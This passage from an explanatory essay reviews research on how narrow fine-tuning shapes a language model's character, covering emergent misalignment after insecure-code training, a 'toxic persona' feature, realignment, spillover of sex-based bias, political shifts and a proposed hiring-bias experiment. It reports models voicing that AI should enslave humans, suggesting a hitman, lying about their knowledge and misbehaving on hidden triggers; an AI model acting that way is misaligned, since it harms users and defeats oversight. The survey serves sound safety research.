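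By the same rule, a slight hiring bias is weak evidence about character. If a fair recruiter accepts 50 percent of a group's borderline candidates and one who favors the group accepts 55 percent, each acceptance multiplies the odds that a recruiter favors the group by 1.1, and each rejection multiplies them by 0.9. One openly biased remark might be enough to tell the two recruiters apart, but it would take hundreds of these decisions.

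Some support for the theory comes from models' activations. Marks and colleagues cite a study by Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in these activations with the Assistant near one end, close to helpful human professionals. The same direction exists in the base models, which suggests that post-training placed the Assistant along a direction that already existed.

Marks and colleagues think the strict Bayesian version of the theory goes too far, because post-training also creates some features that the base model lacks (under 1 percent of features in one study). They add that the features researchers can interpret may mostly be left over from pretraining, which would make the theory look better than it is. They also expect that much longer post-training could weaken the theory, though they saw no sign of this during 2025.

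They also describe behaviour that doesn't fit any character well. When a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it worked out that this was true, answered "No", and then corrected itself. They attribute this to a strong tendency to say no to simple arithmetic questions, and guess that the model was trying, and failing, to combine contradictory traits into one character. A hiring gap could be a similar habit, a slight tendency to say yes when certain names appear.

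A model might also switch characters from task to task. In an invented example from Marks and colleagues, developers train a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to lie, or it could answer those questions as a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. Similarly, a model could play a biased recruiter whenever it sees a résumé and an impartial assistant the rest of the time. The bias would then belong to the recruiter and tell us little about the character that most users meet.

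### From insecure code to hostility

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known experiment behind the theory, first reported in 2025. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security hole, with no comment about it. As they expected, the model then wrote insecure code in more than 80 percent of new tasks.

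The fine-tuned model also became hostile in conversations unrelated to code. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband. On a set of harmless questions, 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, meaning hostile, harmful or deceptive, compared with none before the fine-tuning. The figure was about 50 percent for GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly changed. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

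They ran three comparisons:

- Training on secure code.
- Training the model to comply with harmful requests.
- Training on the same insecure code, with the user asking for it for a purpose such as teaching.

None of these produced similar hostility. The formula predicts this result for the third comparison, which matters most for the character account because the code was identical and only its meaning had changed.

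*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a rival explanation that doesn't require a new character: narrow fine-tuning erodes the good behaviour that post-training had added. Betley and colleagues found evidence against this being the full explanation. They also fine-tuned a base model, which had no such post-training to lose, and it gave misaligned answers at a high rate after training on insecure code but not after training on secure code. However, this base model replied to every question with code, so they put their questions inside a web program, and it isn't clear how far the result applies to ordinary conversation.

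In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o by using sparse autoencoders to compare the model before and after fine-tuning. They found a feature that had become more active, which they named the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it produced more misaligned answers, and weakening it produced fewer. As Marks and colleagues point out, the feature is also active on pretraining text that quotes morally dubious characters. Fine-tuning seems to have moved the model towards a kind of character it could already write.

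The OpenAI researchers also undid the damage with further training on a few hundred harmless examples. A blog post on smaller models, *Emergent misalignment and realignment*, reports a similar recovery and proposes training on optimistic opinions about the future of AI.

Fine-tuning can change what a model seems to prefer as well as what it says. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) uses the coin-toss test, in which a model completes a user's message and tends to favour the side of the coin that leads to a harmless task. After training on reckless advice about sports or money, Llama 3.1 8B favoured the harmful task. Training on bad medical advice left it with no preference. The preference for harmless tasks weakened greatly in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and only somewhat in a 32-billion-parameter one.

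### How common the effect is

Later work suggests that emergent misalignment is less general than the first results implied. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of twelve open models showed it consistently across repeated training runs. It appeared after the model had nearly finished learning the task, so they could often avoid it by stopping training early. Betley and colleagues had been less hopeful about early stopping, though they had followed only one open model through its training.

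Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen narrow datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. One of the eight is discrimination. The questions for it describe two people and invite a stereotyped guess about them, when the right answer is that there isn't enough information. If r is the rate of bad answers before training and r′ the rate afterwards, the shift is

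Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

so a model that went from 10 to 28 percent would score 0.20. The average shifts over the thirteen datasets were:

| Model | All eight behaviours | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.698 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.333 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.245 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.207 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.224 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.170 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.014 |
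| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | −0.001 |

In most of these models, training on data such as bad financial advice also made discriminatory answers more common. The two newest models barely changed. One of them, Qwen3.8, may have changed little because the training method applied to only part of its unusual architecture. Ministral changed the most, but some of its shift may reflect a loss of general ability.

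Training on insecure code raised discrimination by 0.18 on average, but the same models scored zero on the eight questions used by Betley and colleagues. So a model's bias about groups can change without the standard test for bad character detecting it. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once per dataset, and their secure-code comparison used mostly different tasks, so the result needs to be replicated.

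### Habits that spread by resemblance

Several results from 2026 don't fit the idea that any bad training data brings out the same misaligned character. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), one selection of 5 percent of the bad examples produced up to 60 percent misaligned answers, while another selection of the same size produced 20 percent. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that converting the same content from advice to code, or the reverse, greatly reduced the effect. It also describes an attempt to repair a model trained on bad medical advice by removing a "misalignment" direction taken from a model trained on insecure code, which made the medical model worse. Askin (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that misalignment spreads more readily to prompts that set the same kind of task than to prompts on the same subject.

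A malicious person would be malicious in any format. Defenders of the character account can reply that there are many bad characters and that different data select different ones, but the account gives no obvious reason to expect the layout of the text to matter so much.

The experiment closest to demographic bias had a similar result. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained four small models on about 1,000 questions and answers in which choosing by sex is normal, such as which animals to keep for breeding. They then asked the models about equality between men and women, at work and elsewhere. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4 percent to 29–51 percent.

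A farmer who keeps more hens than cockerels is not being sexist, so the training gave no evidence of a prejudiced character. The models did not become hostile in general either, and at most 1.8 percent of their answers to the questions from Betley and colleagues were misaligned. Bakman and colleagues repeated the experiment with privacy and physical safety. The directions for the three kinds of misalignment were almost unrelated to one another, whereas earlier work on emergent misalignment had found very similar directions.

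Their explanation is that the models process a question about breeding stock and a question about staff in much the same way, so training on one changes the answer to the other. When they reduced this similarity during training, misalignment fell in most cases. They had designed the test questions to resemble the training questions, which contributes to the effect, but in the privacy experiment the effect persisted after thorough rewording.

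The models learned to discriminate in one setting and then did so in another, probably because the questions were alike. This is a problem for the view that a behavior's spread to new settings is a sign of character. It also counts somewhat against the simplest version of the view that bias is a surface habit, which predicts that the habit would stay in the setting where it was trained.

### From personnel advice to politics

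Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, give the character account better support. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on just 50 answers to workplace questions on topics such as hiring, performance reviews and conflicts. The answers read like a consultant's advice, explained individual complaints by the structure of the organisation, and took the side of the affected employee. They scored the political lean of the model's answers on other subjects from 0 to 1. On average the model moved 0.152 to the left, about 90 percent as far as a model trained on 200 left-leaning answers about economics moved (0.168). Training on right-leaning answers about economics moved the model 0.186 to the right.

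The economics training changed answers about criminal justice, the environment and even holidays, but hardly affected answers to neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing. It also changed answers about race. When asked about Black people, the model trained on right-leaning economics attributed the remaining disparities mainly to skills and preferences rather than discrimination. People's economic views often go together with their views on these other topics, but the economics answers used in training didn't mention them.

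Some of these shifts can't be changes in character, though. Models trained on right-leaning economics also chose starboard over port more often (58 to 62 percent of the time, up from 47 percent before). Conservative economic views give no reason to prefer starboard, and Graham and colleagues suggest that the cause is a shallow association between words. The political shifts were also much smaller in another model, Gemma-3 12B, at 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. Even training on "balanced" economics answers moved GPT-4.1 to the right, so experiments like this need a control group.

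Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, used a weaker cue and got a less clear result. Terry trained one copy of a Qwen model to name teams from the American South as its favourites and another to name teams from coastal states, expecting the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Instead, their answers to political questions changed in similar ways, with both models showing more support for gun rights and abortion. When Terry asked the coastal model to explain its strong support for abortion, one reply was "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". The training had probably made both models less coherent, which a researcher who tested only one of them could have mistaken for a change in politics.

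### What else changes when researchers remove a bias

Debiasing studies work in the other direction, reducing one bias and measuring the rest. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) reports that training against bias about sex and race alone also shifted scores for nationality, religion and social class. BERT's overall score fell from 60.5 to 51.9, where 50 means no preference for stereotyped sentences. BERT is a small, older model that fills in missing words and has no Assistant character that could have become fairer, so biases about different groups can evidently be linked without one.

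*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) finds that reducing one bias sometimes reduced others and sometimes made them worse. Bias about religion showed both the largest improvements and the largest deteriorations. If the training had made the model's character fairer, most of the other biases should have decreased.

Other narrow training appears to change only the trait it targets. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), models trained on women's ratings of toxicity became slightly less toxic than models trained on men's, but showed no detectable change in emotional awareness. The effect on toxicity was small, so the study could have missed a small spillover.

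### The experiment that is missing

Researchers do not seem to have trained a model to favour one group in hiring and then measured its politics, its honesty and its treatment of people elsewhere. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) has part of the design, since it trains three models to remove gender bias and compares nine attributes before and after. The full experiment would put a bias in. Researchers would fine-tune several copies of one model on the same résumés, with the same overall acceptance rate, and give each copy a different rule:

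- Favour Black applicants when the decision is close.
- Favour White applicants when it is close.
- Favour applicants with an odd application number.
- Favour nobody.

The odd-number rule would show how much any arbitrary rule disturbs the model. If the two racial rules affect the model's politics through its character, they should push its politics in opposite directions, whereas Terry's two models moved in the same direction. Each rule would need several training runs. The later tests should look as little like a résumé decision as possible, or they would mostly measure the resemblance that Bakman and colleagues found.

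| What to measure afterwards | Surface account | Value account | Character account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans and medical triage | Little change | Same group favoured | Same group favoured where such a person would favour it |
| Politics and manners | Little change | Little change | Shift towards people who hold that bias |
| Choices while playing someone else | Little change | Bias persists | Bias changes with the role |

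Another set of copies would learn the same rules, but each prompt would include the employer's order to follow them. If the character account is right, most of the spread should then disappear, as it did when users asked for insecure code.

Testing the effect on honesty requires a separate comparison between copies trained to state the rule openly and copies trained to give a neutral excuse. Marks and colleagues expect that training a model to claim ignorance of instructions it can see would make the Assistant more willing to lie. By the same logic, learning to give excuses should harm honesty more than learning the favouritism does. This would be useful to know because the hiring models in earlier studies gave neutral reasons for biased decisions.

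### Wide effects that are easy to reverse

Fine-tuning on 50 answers about personnel policy can shift a model's politics, which suggests that its habits are connected and that a hiring bias could be part of a broader pattern. But a few hundred harmless examples can restore a hostile model, so whatever connects the habits seems easy to change. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), extra pretraining text about well-behaved AI made some models behave well, but they still became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning.

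These conclusions are compatible, because a trait can affect much of what someone does and still be easy to change. Someone who changes party after one conversation had real political opinions before it, which affected how they voted and what they read, but held them loosely. A model's character may be similar. For an employer, how much a trait affects matters more than how easily it changes, since the model that screens applicants stays the same until somebody retrains it.

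Reversal may also be less complete than it looks. Domingues and colleagues cite a finding by Dubiński and colleagues that some common remedies leave a model that passes the standard tests but still misbehaves when the prompt contains the right trigger. In the privacy experiment by Bakman and colleagues, adding up to 4,000 general examples of safe answers did not reliably reduce the misalignment, but 50 good answers to questions like the ones in the test removed it. If the misalignment were a broad change of character, the general examples should have reduced it.

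What we can learn from a bias also depends on how it got into the model. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, so the code itself was no evidence about the model's character. The hostility that followed was informative because they hadn't trained the model to be hostile. Likewise, if a developer rewards a model for interviewing more women, the resulting gap mainly shows that the reward worked. If the gap appears after training on something else, a change of character could explain it, but so could resemblance to the training data, since the sexist answers in the breeding experiment weren't directly trained either.

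Nobody outside the companies knows which kind of bias the hiring gap in commercial models is. In the open models that Wang and colleagues studied, ordinary post-training strengthened the bias. They suspect this came from training conversations that defend equal treatment, not from examples of decisions about résumés. If so, the developers unintentionally produced a preference while teaching equality, which would be better evidence about the models' character than a preference the developers had rewarded directly.
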